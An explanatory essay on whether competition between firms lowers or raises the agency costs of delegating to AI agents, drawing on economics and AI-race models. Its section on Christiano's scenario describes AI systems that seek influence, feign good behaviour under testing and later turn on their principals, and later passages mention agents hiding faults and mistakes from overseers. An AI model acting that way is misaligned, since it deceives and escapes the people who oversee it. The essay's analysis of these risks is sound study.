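# Does Competition Between Firms Reduce or Increase the Costs of Delegating to AI Agents?

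## Agency costs and the two claims about competition

Agency costs are what a person or an organisation loses by having somebody else do a job. Economists call whoever delegates the job the principal and whoever does it the agent. For example, managers are agents of their company's shareholders, and a lawyer is an agent of the client. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Firms now also delegate to AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement, and most of these firms have competitors. Whether this competition lowers or raises the costs of delegation is disputed.

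### What delegation costs

Suppose a homeowner hires a painter to repaint the outside of her house. Good work takes a day of sanding and priming first, but once the paint is dry, nobody can tell whether he did that preparation until a winter has passed. The homeowner can come home at noon to check or pay a surveyor to do it, and the time or money she spends is monitoring. The painter can promise to redo at his own expense anything that peels within two years. Economists call this kind of guarantee bonding. Some boards at the back will still go unsanded, and the value she loses as a result is the residual loss.

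In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. They counted budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring, along with inspection.

An agency rent, by contrast, is what the agent gains, beyond the minimum needed to get it to do the work, because the principal cannot see everything it does. Suppose proper preparation costs the painter $400 in effort, and paint survives the winter nine times in ten on prepared boards and five times in ten on unprepared ones. On top of a fixed fee for the rest of the job, the homeowner offers a bonus *b* if the paint survives, but she cannot fine him if it peels. He will prepare the boards only if 0.9*b* − 400 is at least 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least $1,000. On average he then collects $900 for $400 of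 effort, and the other $500 is his rent. If she could watch him all day at no cost, she would pay him $400 for the preparation and he would earn no rent. In general, where effort costs *c* and the chance of a good result is *p* with effort and *q* without it, the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*), which grows as good and bad work become harder to tell apart by their results.

Now suppose the homeowner pays the bonus only if a surveyor passes the work. He passes prepared boards nine times in ten, as before, but unprepared ones only one time in ten. The bonus she needs to offer falls to $500 and the painter's rent to $50. The surveyor saves her $450 in rent, so she should hire him if he charges less than that. Otherwise, she should do without him and accept the higher rent.

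Jensen and Meckling derived the same rule for a company. When an owner-manager sells part of his firm to outsiders, each dollar of the firm's money that he then spends on his own comfort costs him only his share of it, or 95 cents if he has kept 95 percent of the shares. Outsiders who spend an amount *M* on monitoring can hold these perquisites down to *F*(*M*), though each further dollar of monitoring achieves less than the one before. A firm that would be worth *V* with no perquisites and no monitoring is then worth *V* − *F*(*M*) − *M*. More monitoring makes the firm worth less once another dollar of it prevents less than a dollar of waste.

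The firm with the lowest agency costs is therefore not necessarily the best-monitored one. For example, a firm that spends $30 million a year monitoring its agents and loses $20 million through their remaining mistakes has agency costs of $50 million. A rival that spends $10 million and loses $30 million has agency costs of $40 million, so it has the advantage if the two compete on price, even though its agents do more damage. Competition that lowers agency costs may thus lower monitoring too, and evidence that firms under competitive pressure monitor less does not by itself show that their agency costs have risen.

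The vocabulary also applies to AI, though imperfectly. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, as a principal-agent problem with agency costs. He borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in which a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. If the user is a firm, its instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to approach and how to market the goods. Monitoring might mean having staff read the agent's logs or requiring a person to approve large purchases. The residual loss would come from anything the agent did that the firm would have stopped had it known, such as posting misleading listings or buying goods that nobody wants. Kolt points out that an agent running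 an online business could make a profit, which is easy to measure, by ethically dubious means, which are harder to measure. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty to that of incomplete contracts, because a designer cannot specify a reward for every case, just as two companies cannot write a contract for every contingency.

Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, each dollar spent on monitoring would then prevent less waste. Where monitoring works badly, the cheapest course may be to spend very little on it and accept the losses, or not to delegate at all.

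Of these costs, rents are the hardest to apply to AI agents, because a program draws no wage. If an AI agent earns anything like a rent, it consists of resources that the agent can use for purposes other than its principal's, such as computing time or money in an account it controls. A system that the firm switches off after every task has little chance to accumulate them. Monitoring and residual loss are therefore more immediate concerns for a firm deciding how much work to delegate, while rents matter more to the argument about where AI systems might end up in the long run.

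### Three kinds of competition

People who argue about how competition affects agency costs often mean different kinds of competition. The most familiar kind is competition between principals for customers. Firms sell rival products, a somewhat better or cheaper product wins somewhat more business, and a firm whose agents waste money must either charge more or earn less.

A race is competition in which being first, or ahead, brings a large share of the reward. Two laboratories seeking the same patent are in a race. A laboratory that spends an hour on checking pays the checker's wage and also loses some chance of winning. Writers also use the word loosely. Kolt describes OpenAI and its competitors as being in "a fierce race to win market share", but this is a race in the strict sense only if market share won early is hard for others to win back.

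Agents also compete for work. Several painters bid for the house, or several AI models could run the online shop. Jensen and Meckling thought this kind of competition limits agency costs, because a manager who is easier to replace can get away with less. They thought competition in product markets limits these costs much less. In their account, an owner-manager who has sold shares runs the firm at less than its full value whether its markets are competitive or monopolistic. Product-market competition could still change the size of the loss, but not eliminate it.

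Competition between agents for work reduces agency rents, whereas competition between firms reduces monopoly rents, the extra profit that a firm makes because its customers cannot buy elsewhere. A software company with ten strong rivals could earn no monopoly profit and still overpay every contractor whose work it cannot check.

Even competition between agents cannot always eliminate their rent, as the painter example shows. Ten more painters would not bring down the $1,000 bonus, because they would all skip the sanding if the bonus were any smaller. They can underbid each other only by accepting a lower fixed fee or by leaving a deposit that they lose if the paint peels. If the fee can go no lower and no painter has money for a deposit, whoever is hired keeps the remaining rent. An AI agent with no property of its own is in a similar position, but its developer can offer refunds and guarantees.

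The same rivalry can belong under more than one of these headings. When AI developers compete for business clients, a client sees agents competing for its work and can switch if one disappoints. The developers, which are themselves principals of the systems they train and deploy, see a contest for customers, and perhaps a race.

### The quarrel over Christiano's scenario

Much of the present argument goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a failure in two parts that is slower than the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. Christiano thought that picture was probably wrong.

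One part concerns proxies, the measurable stand-ins people use for what they care about. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it searches through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever scores best. Christiano expected companies to keep delivering value to consumers, as measured by profit, until most of the profit came from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. For a while people would notice such problems and fix the proxies, but eventually the whole system would become too complicated for people to fix by reasoning about it.

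The other part concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers select systems that do well in training, but this does not remove influence-seeking systems, because doing well helps them gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may only teach them to appear well-behaved. They would make themselves useful for as long as usefulness brought them influence. The danger comes when people depend so heavily on automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once, because influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the breakdown than from continued service.

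In describing the scenario, Christiano wrote that influence-seeking patterns tend to take over large systems "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them." But he also expected that states that slowed down would quickly fall behind their rivals, economically and militarily.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected that the fear did not fit what economists know about agency. He distinguished agency rents from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what he wants whether or not the agent gains. He thought it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If agents produce value *V* for a principal and a share *k* is lost through agency problems, the principal keeps (1 − *k*)*V*. More capable agents who double *V* also double what the principal keeps, as long as *k* stays the same. As Hanson read Christiano's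 scenario, *k* would have to rise so steeply that people ended up catastrophically worse off than before.

Hanson knew of nothing in the academic work on agency to support this. Economists have found that agency relations get harder when more of what agents know and do is hidden, when results are noisier, when agents are more unusual, and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more problems, other things being equal. The agents in their models are typically perfectly rational, yet they typically extract only limited rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with abler managers. He allowed that something may be special about AI, but argued that those who believe so have to explain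 what it is.

The models are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Economists build each one for a narrow situation, and a small change in what the principal can observe, or in how effort turns into results, can greatly change the best contract. Modest rents in one setting are therefore poor evidence that rents will be modest in another. On its own, this objection is weak because anyone can raise it against any theory, and a comment under Hanson's post dismisses such replies as "generic excuses."

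A more specific gap, central to the dispute, is that economists have seldom modelled a weak principal with a more capable agent. In most of the models Hanson relies on, both are perfectly rational and the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the agent can never think of a move the principal overlooked. That agents extract modest rents from their equals is therefore weak evidence of what they would extract from a principal they could outwit.

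Economists also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, so agents in their models behave tolerably partly because somebody can punish them. Child kings could not always rely on such enforcement. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, took the throne from the twelve-year-old Edward V in 1483 while serving as his protector. One case proves nothing about averages, and adult kings have also lost their thrones to their servants.

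Rents are also too narrow a measure of what Christiano feared. His AI systems could earn ordinary rents on each task while their principals grew richer. The worst harm in his scenario comes later, when the systems use their accumulated influence against the people they served. Similarly, a steward who overcharges his lord a little every year and spends the money on a private army has earned an agency rent, but the size of that rent doesn't measure the harm the army could do. Hanson's objection still has force against anyone who expects AI agents to exploit their principals on the job, but it has much less against the later part of Christiano's scenario.

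It is still unclear how large the rents of AI agents will be. Harder tasks and poorer monitoring would raise them. Easy copying should lower them, because a firm can start another AI agent far more easily than it can train another employee, and more agents would then compete for the work. But copies of one model are not independent rivals, since they are likely to share the same faults and may find it easy to coordinate. Hanson himself lists such coordination among the things that make agency harder.

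### The two claims

The argument in Hanson's post does not depend on competition between principals. His child monarch faces no rival monarchs, and the argument would be the same if only one firm existed. Concluding from modest rents that markets keep AI agents under control requires a further claim about what happens to firms that control their agents badly. Fama and Jensen (1983) made a claim of this kind about human organisations, arguing that the separation of decision-making from risk-bearing survives partly because organisations have found effective ways to control the agency problems it creates. Applied to AI, the discipline claim is that competition between firms lowers agency costs, because firms whose agents serve them badly lose business to rivals that control theirs better.

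The opposing claim, the race claim, is that competition raises agency costs because firms that delegate more and check less get ahead of more careful firms, especially when the leader takes most of the reward. It starts from Christiano's remark about states that slow down and fall behind, and from the idea that a principal under enough pressure, such as in a war, may do best to delegate despite a serious risk it can see.

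## The case that competition punishes firms with badly controlled agents

If an agent wastes $1 million of a firm's money, the owner loses $1 million whether the firm is a monopoly or has ten rivals. Owners therefore have the same reason to prevent waste with or without competitors, which is why Jensen and Meckling expected competition in product markets to do little to reduce agency costs.

The discipline claim needs an account of what competition adds to this motive, and economists have proposed several. Competition may force badly run firms to close, whatever their owners want. An owner may be able to judge her own agent's performance by looking at rivals' results. An agent may work harder for fear that the firm will fail. Lower costs may win business from rivals, which gives the owner more to gain from cutting waste. Most of these economists had human managers in mind, and some of their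 explanations fit AI agents much better than others.

### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever anyone's motives and whether the results came from reasoning or accident. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners.

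Suppose that a hundred online shops let AI agents buy their stock. Half of them require a person to approve every large purchase, which costs $200,000 a year. The other half have no approval rule and lose $500,000 a year on purchases that a person would have stopped. If competition leaves each shop with $300,000 a year before these costs, the shops with approvals earn $100,000 a year and the others lose $200,000 a year until they close. After a few years, every surviving shop has an approval rule, even though no owner ever compared the two policies. A monopolist earning $5 million a year could absorb the $500,000 loss and stay in business without ever adopting the rule.

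This mechanism also applies to AI agents because it acts on the firm, so it works even if the agent has no wage to lose and no fear of dismissal. A shop with wasteful software runs out of money just as a shop with wasteful purchasing staff does, provided the shop itself bears the loss.

But a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf." If all hundred shops rent their agents from one developer, and the agents share a fault that nobody has found, the fault costs every shop about the same. Prices settle high enough to cover that cost, and no shop closes because of it.

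Economists often draw a stronger conclusion from survival, namely that firms in competitive markets act as if they had worked out the most profitable course. If this held for AI agents, surviving firms would spend roughly the right amount on monitoring them. This conclusion goes further than Alchian's, which required only that survivors make some profit. It also depends on unprofitable firms running out of money, and a start-up whose investors cover its losses can keep a bad policy for years.

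Good practice must also be able to spread. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, remark that few things are as easy to imitate as the way a firm is organised, and that they know of no patent on an organisational form. Easy imitation helps a good method of checking AI agents spread quickly, but it also leaves little reward for the firm that paid to find the method, because rivals can wait and copy it.

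Luck weakens the mechanism further. Alchian used an example from Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long survival does not prove that it was well run. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

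For AI agents, luck matters most where failures are rare and large. Suppose a firm can spend $2 million a year on checks that prevent a disaster that would cost $200 million and otherwise has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The checks are worth having, because they prevent an average loss of $4 million a year. Yet after ten years, about 82 percent of the firms without checks will have had no disaster, and each will have saved $20 million. Selection would eventually favour the careful firms, but only if conditions stayed the same for long enough, and they may not, because an approval rule that suits this year's agents may be useless or unnecessary with next year's.

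The argument that firms with badly controlled agents will not survive is therefore stronger for frequent, moderate losses than for rare disasters. If an agent wastes a little money every day, the losses soon show in the firm's accounts, even if the firm is otherwise lucky.

### Learning from rivals' results

Holmstrom and Tirole thought that Jensen and Meckling had missed a difference between monopolies and competitive firms in what an owner can find out. If the homeowner's paint peels after a hard winter and she knows nothing about other houses, she cannot tell whether to blame the painter or the frost. But if she sees that the paint on ten similar houses in her street has held, she has good reason to blame the painter.

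In the simplest version of this argument, an agent's result is *x* = *a* + *θ* + *ε*, where *a* is what the agent contributes, *θ* is a shock that hits the whole industry and *ε* is the firm's own luck. Suppose industry shocks typically move a shop's monthly profit by $30,000 and the shop's own luck moves it by $10,000, measured as standard deviations. An owner who sees only her own accounts faces noise of about $32,000, so she would struggle to detect a $20,000 shortfall caused by the agent's bad work. If she can subtract the average result of ten similar shops, the industry shock cancels out and the remaining noise is about $10,500, so the shortfall is nearly twice as large as the noise.

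Better information of this kind should lower the agent's rent, and it spares the agent from paying for bad luck that hit everybody.

Competition may help even if the owner never looks at her rivals' accounts, because rivals' decisions affect the price her firm can charge. Hart (1983) modeled this effect in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*. Suppose a product sells for $100, costs $80 to make if the manager works properly, and must earn the owner $20. Materials then become $10 cheaper for the whole industry, but the owner does not notice. If the price stays at $100, the manager can waste $10 on every unit and still hand over $20. If rivals respond to the lower cost by producing more, and the price falls to $92, he can waste only $2.

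In Hart's model, the rivals that expand are firms run by their owners, who waste nothing. The more of these owner-run firms there are, the further the price falls when costs fall, and the less room hired managers have for slack. But as Holmstrom and Tirole point out, the result depends on the odd assumption that hired managers regard any income below a certain minimum as a catastrophe and care nothing for income above it. They therefore work just hard enough to reach the minimum, and a lower price forces them to work harder.

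Scharfstein (1988) modeled managers with more ordinary tastes, who value extra money, and found that competition can make the incentive problem worse. When competition changes, owners adjust managers' pay, and the managers' response depends on how much they want the money. He concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives.

An AI agent resembles neither kind of manager. Its response to a harder profit target depends on its training, which may not have given it anything like a desire for income. It might search harder for savings, or it might cut quality where nobody measures it. For AI, Hart's result is therefore weak support for the discipline claim, and Scharfstein's reversal is equally weak evidence against it.

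Competition can also make it harder for owners to judge an agent's work. When an online shop's sales fall in March, its agent may have worked badly, or a rival may have cut its prices. Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, modelled firms in which competition makes it harder to infer a manager's action from the firm's output, so owners must pay more to induce effort. In the painter example, if the chance of a good result with effort fell from 0.9 to 0.7, while the chance without effort stayed at 0.5, his rent would double from $500 to $1,000.

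Golan and colleagues also give conditions under which more competition leads every firm to settle for low effort from its managers. In their model, a firm's value can rise even as its managers work less hard, so rising profits or share prices are not good evidence of better control. This complicates statistical tests on human managers.

Competition can make it easier or harder for an owner to judge her AI agent, depending on what else affects her firm's results. Shocks that hit all firms alike, such as a change in the price of fuel, cancel out when she compares her firm with others. But a rival's price cut helps the rival and hurts her firm, so comparing the two makes her agent look even worse than her firm's results alone would.

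The blurring may be less serious for AI agents, because an owner does not have to judge an agent by results alone. She can keep a log of every purchase it made and every message it sent. But reading the logs costs money, and an owner who cannot tell why the agent acted as it did may still misjudge it.

Of these ideas, simple comparison carries over best to AI agents. A firm can notice that its agent does worse than a rival's and replace it without a bonus scheme or any theory of the agent's goals. With AI, however, a monopoly can make comparisons too. Farrell (2001), in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, argued that a monopoly wastes money partly because it cannot make its top managers compete in tournaments. But it can easily give the same task to two AI agents, or repeat last month's work with another developer's model, and so get some of the information that rivals used to provide.

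Comparing firms' results doesn't reveal a fault that all their agents share. Suppose every shop in an industry rents the same model, and the model hides a tenth of its mistakes. An owner who subtracts the industry average from her own results removes the effect of this fault along with the effects of shared conditions such as the weather, so her agent looks normal.

Comparing managers with their competitors may even encourage firms to use the same AI model. Holmstrom and Tirole suspected that managers who expect this comparison choose similar activities to avoid exposure, and suggested heavy bank lending to poor countries as a possible example. A manager choosing an AI system has a similar reason to pick the popular one, since a failure that everybody shares will harm his career less.

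### The threat of closure

In *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, Schmidt (1997) considered a manager who fears losing his job. Competition makes the firm more likely to close, so the manager works harder to save it. But competition also reduces the firm's profits, so the owner may gain less from making him work hard. Schmidt identified circumstances in which more competition always increases the manager's effort. In general, however, either effect can be larger, and he gave an example in which effort rises as the first rivals enter a monopolist's market, then falls as more enter.

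In a hypothetical example, a manager can cut the cost of each unit by $1, but only with effort he would not make for less than $50,000. The owner cannot see the effort, so she must pay for good results instead. She pays $112,500 on average, which is 2.25 times the value of the effort, the same ratio as for the painter who collected an average of $900 for $400 of effort. If her firm is a monopoly that sells 100,000 units, the cut would save only $100,000, so she does not pay for it.

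With a few rivals, the firm sells 60,000 units and might close. Suppose that the effort reduces the chance of closure by 20 percentage points and that closure would cost the manager $200,000. The effort then saves the manager an expected $40,000, so the bonus has to supply only the other $10,000 of motivation, at a cost to the owner of $22,500. She pays it because she gains $60,000 from the lower costs, even ignoring what closure would cost her. With many rivals, the firm sells only 15,000 units. The owner's gain falls to $15,000, which is less than the cost of the bonus, so she doesn't pay it and the manager doesn't make the effort.

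An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the closure of the firm that uses it gives it no reason to do better work, unless its training has given it some preference about continuing to run. Without the $40,000 incentive that fear of closure gives the manager, the owner in the example would not pay for effort at any level of competition. An owner of AI agents would buy monitoring instead of paying a bonus, but lower profits would still weaken the reason to buy it, because a saving on each unit is worth less to a firm that sells fewer units.

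An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described would have influence to lose, but a stronger threat of losing it might only lead the system to hide its faults better.

The threat of failure does affect the people who decide how closely to monitor the agents. A head of operations who fears for her firm may read the agents' logs more carefully, because an expensive mistake could bankrupt the firm. But she may equally well dismiss the people who read the logs, to save their wages. Schmidt's manager can save his firm only by working harder, whereas somebody in charge of AI agents can cut costs either by controlling them better or by controlling them less.

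Developers also risk losing clients to competitors. The economist Eugene Fama made a similar argument about managers, that they behave well because poor results reduce what other employers will pay them. Holmstrom and Tirole, who examine this argument, accept that reputation has some effect but doubt that it removes the problem. A manager who cares about his reputation chooses projects that make him look able, which may not be the ones that add the most to the firm's value. Similarly, a developer has the most reason to improve what its clients can see and measure.

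### Tsoy's model of firms that share a provider

The remaining answer to Jensen and Meckling concerns the owner's motive. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one provider supplies a large language model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

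The game has four stages. First, the provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee for access. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it. The participants look ahead at every stage, so Tsoy solves the game starting from the last stage.

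In the model, safety investment means collecting data for safety training. In a simple case of his formula, an agency's cost per unit is *a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*), where *k* is the amount of data the agency collects and *n* is the amount the provider collects. The second term is the cost of accidents that better training would prevent. The formula uses the square root of *n* because the provider's data fit each agency's work less well than the agency's own data do. However, the provider's data help all the agencies at once.

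Each agency weighs the price of data, *λ*, against the profit it loses through accidents. It adds data until *k* + √*n* reaches √(*Ab*/*λ*), where *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per unit rises. If the provider has already reached that level, the agency adds nothing. Competition therefore affects an agency's safety spending only through *A*.

When five agencies offer services that are partial substitutes, halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, his formulas imply that an agency that saves $300 in accident costs increases its profit by about $350. It gains more than it saves because its lower costs allow it to sell more, and its rivals respond by selling a little less. A monopolist would gain only the $300. Jensen and Meckling were therefore not quite right, at least in markets of this kind, that an owner has the same motive to prevent a given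 loss with or without rivals.

The four rivals lose about $50 each, so the group's total profit rises by only $150. If the agencies could agree on safety spending while still competing for customers, they would base their decision on that $150 rather than on the $350 that each agency gains individually. Because they decide separately, in this simple case they reach a safety level about 53 percent higher than the level that would maximise their joint profit.

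This illustrates Tsoy's finding that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. If customers' gains from lower prices also count, the $300 saving is worth $375 in total, and the five agencies invest slightly too little. They would invest too much by this standard if their services were much closer substitutes. Neither calculation includes harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for.

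The result also does not mean that more competitors make each firm safer. In the same example, each agency chooses a safety level about 17 percent lower when there are five agencies than when there are two. Each agency sells less, so it has fewer accidents to prevent and gains less from preventing them. Owners in Schmidt's model value their managers' effort less for much the same reason. The provider, by contrast, invests more when it has more clients. Tsoy combines the two effects and finds that additional firms can reduce the total at first and increase it once there are many of them.

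The provider may still invest too little because it pays for its safety training before it bargains over fees, and the agencies then have no reason to repay the full cost. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay by subscription, the provider collects half of the value that its investment creates. In the simple case above, it then gathers only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies also add data of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each one bargains alone. Tsoy also considers fees charged by the amount of text processed, which weaken the provider's incentive further.

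When the provider underinvests, agencies that add their own data make up the difference and keep their chatbots as safe as before, but five agencies then pay separately for something the provider could have supplied once. If the agencies add nothing and depend entirely on the provider, the chatbots can become less safe.

Tsoy's model can support the discipline claim only for ordinary accidents, whose frequency falls smoothly and predictably as training data increase. A chatbot misstating cancellation rules is one example. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model doesn't cover an agent that behaves well for years and then causes a disaster, because there may be no earlier accidents from which to estimate the effect of more training.

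Two further assumptions exclude races from the model. First, safety training costs money but doesn't make the chatbot less useful or give rivals time to get ahead. Second, access to the language model never gives one firm a large enough advantage to drive the others out of the market. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall and safety investment stays the same, but no provider gains anything by releasing a model first.

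## The case that races reward firms that delegate more and monitor less

War offers a simple example of the pressure to delegate despite a known risk. Suppose two evenly matched countries are fighting, and officers on both sides approve every strike. Either government could let an AI agent pick the targets instead, which would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent if the enemy kept its officers. The agent also has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both governments consider the gap between disaster and defeat as large as the gap between defeat and victory, so delegating is still the better choice for each. Once both have delegated, their chances of winning are even again, but there are now two agents that might cause a disaster. Neither government can go back to its officers without giving the other side an advantage, and neutral countries share the danger without having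 any say.

Firms in a race face the same problem when checking takes time. Suppose two laboratories use AI agents to write the code for a new product. The first to finish earns $1 billion and the other earns nothing. Having people review the code costs a laboratory $1 million and delays it by three weeks, but cuts the chance of a fault that destroys the product's whole value from 5 percent to 1 percent. A laboratory without a rival would pay for the review, because it saves $40 million on average. If both laboratories review, each has an even chance of winning and expects about $494 million. If only one reviews, the other finishes first and expects $950 million. If neither reviews, each expects $475 million. Each laboratory therefore skips the review whatever the other does, and their combined agency costs rise from $12 million to $50 million. Tsoy's model leaves out such delays.

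### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety teams give up in such a race when they can choose any level of it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

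A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At *μ* = 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by dropping all precautions, but at *μ* = 5 doing so closes only a fifth of the gap.

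In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams choose one fifth and cause a disaster 80 percent of the time.

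If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong ones don't need to take. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety *Δ* lower than the leader's, so winning would be worth only *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, which means a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without being overtaken.

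The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When teams know each other's skill, an extra team makes it more likely that the leader has a close rival, which tempts the leader to take risks.

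Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge in their model. The result depends on their assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once. A team cannot slow down, watch whether its rivals do the same and speed up again if they don't, so it can use information about them only to decide how much risk it needs to take to win.

In later models, the number of firms also affects whether the race is worth running. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says this is because a catastrophe would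 hit a firm whether or not it took part, according to an account by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each firm $10 billion, and four firms are already in a race that has a 30 percent chance of causing one. A fifth firm expects to lose $3 billion if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent, but the firm has a one in five chance of winning $8 billion if there is no catastrophe. Joining reduces its expected loss to about $2.1 billion, so it joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced.

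More resources always speed up the race in this model. They can still lower the risk when there are few firms, because part of the extra goes into safety, but they raise it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate two reasons why laboratories race. A faster laboratory has a better chance of commercial leadership, and each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In his model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

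If Gan removes the contest and leaves the other reason in place, more than 90 percent of the gap between those two risks disappears. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if he removes the other reason first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate what real laboratories will do. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusts how strongly speed affects the prize until racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. He therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives cannot explain, even if it came from something else, such as overconfidence.

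His model separates the effects of haste from those of neglecting safety. In his model, the laboratories devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. Requiring them all to devote 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because they still reach dangerous capabilities before they have learned enough to control them. A firm can therefore spend heavily on control and still be dangerous because it delegates too much too soon.

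In Gan's model, some danger comes from training stronger systems and some from keeping existing systems in use. When most of it comes from existing systems, however, a slower schedule can add danger, because people spend longer living with systems they do not fully control.

The models differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to more safety leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one laboratory does, but only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan notes that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is structured and may not reinforce restraint.

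Whether a rival responds also depends on what it can see. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to permanently stop developing a technology. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has developed the technology, and it ends when both firms stop. A further step raises a firm's later profits by some percentage but may also destroy them. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where the chance of disaster outweighs the gain from a further step, even for a firm that expects its rival to stay where it is. At that point either firm can stop, confident that the other will see this and stop too.

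A monopolist would also develop the technology to some extent, but it would stop at that same point or earlier. With good information, competition can therefore make the outcome more dangerous, but the race still ends. If news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by stopping alone and disaster is certain.

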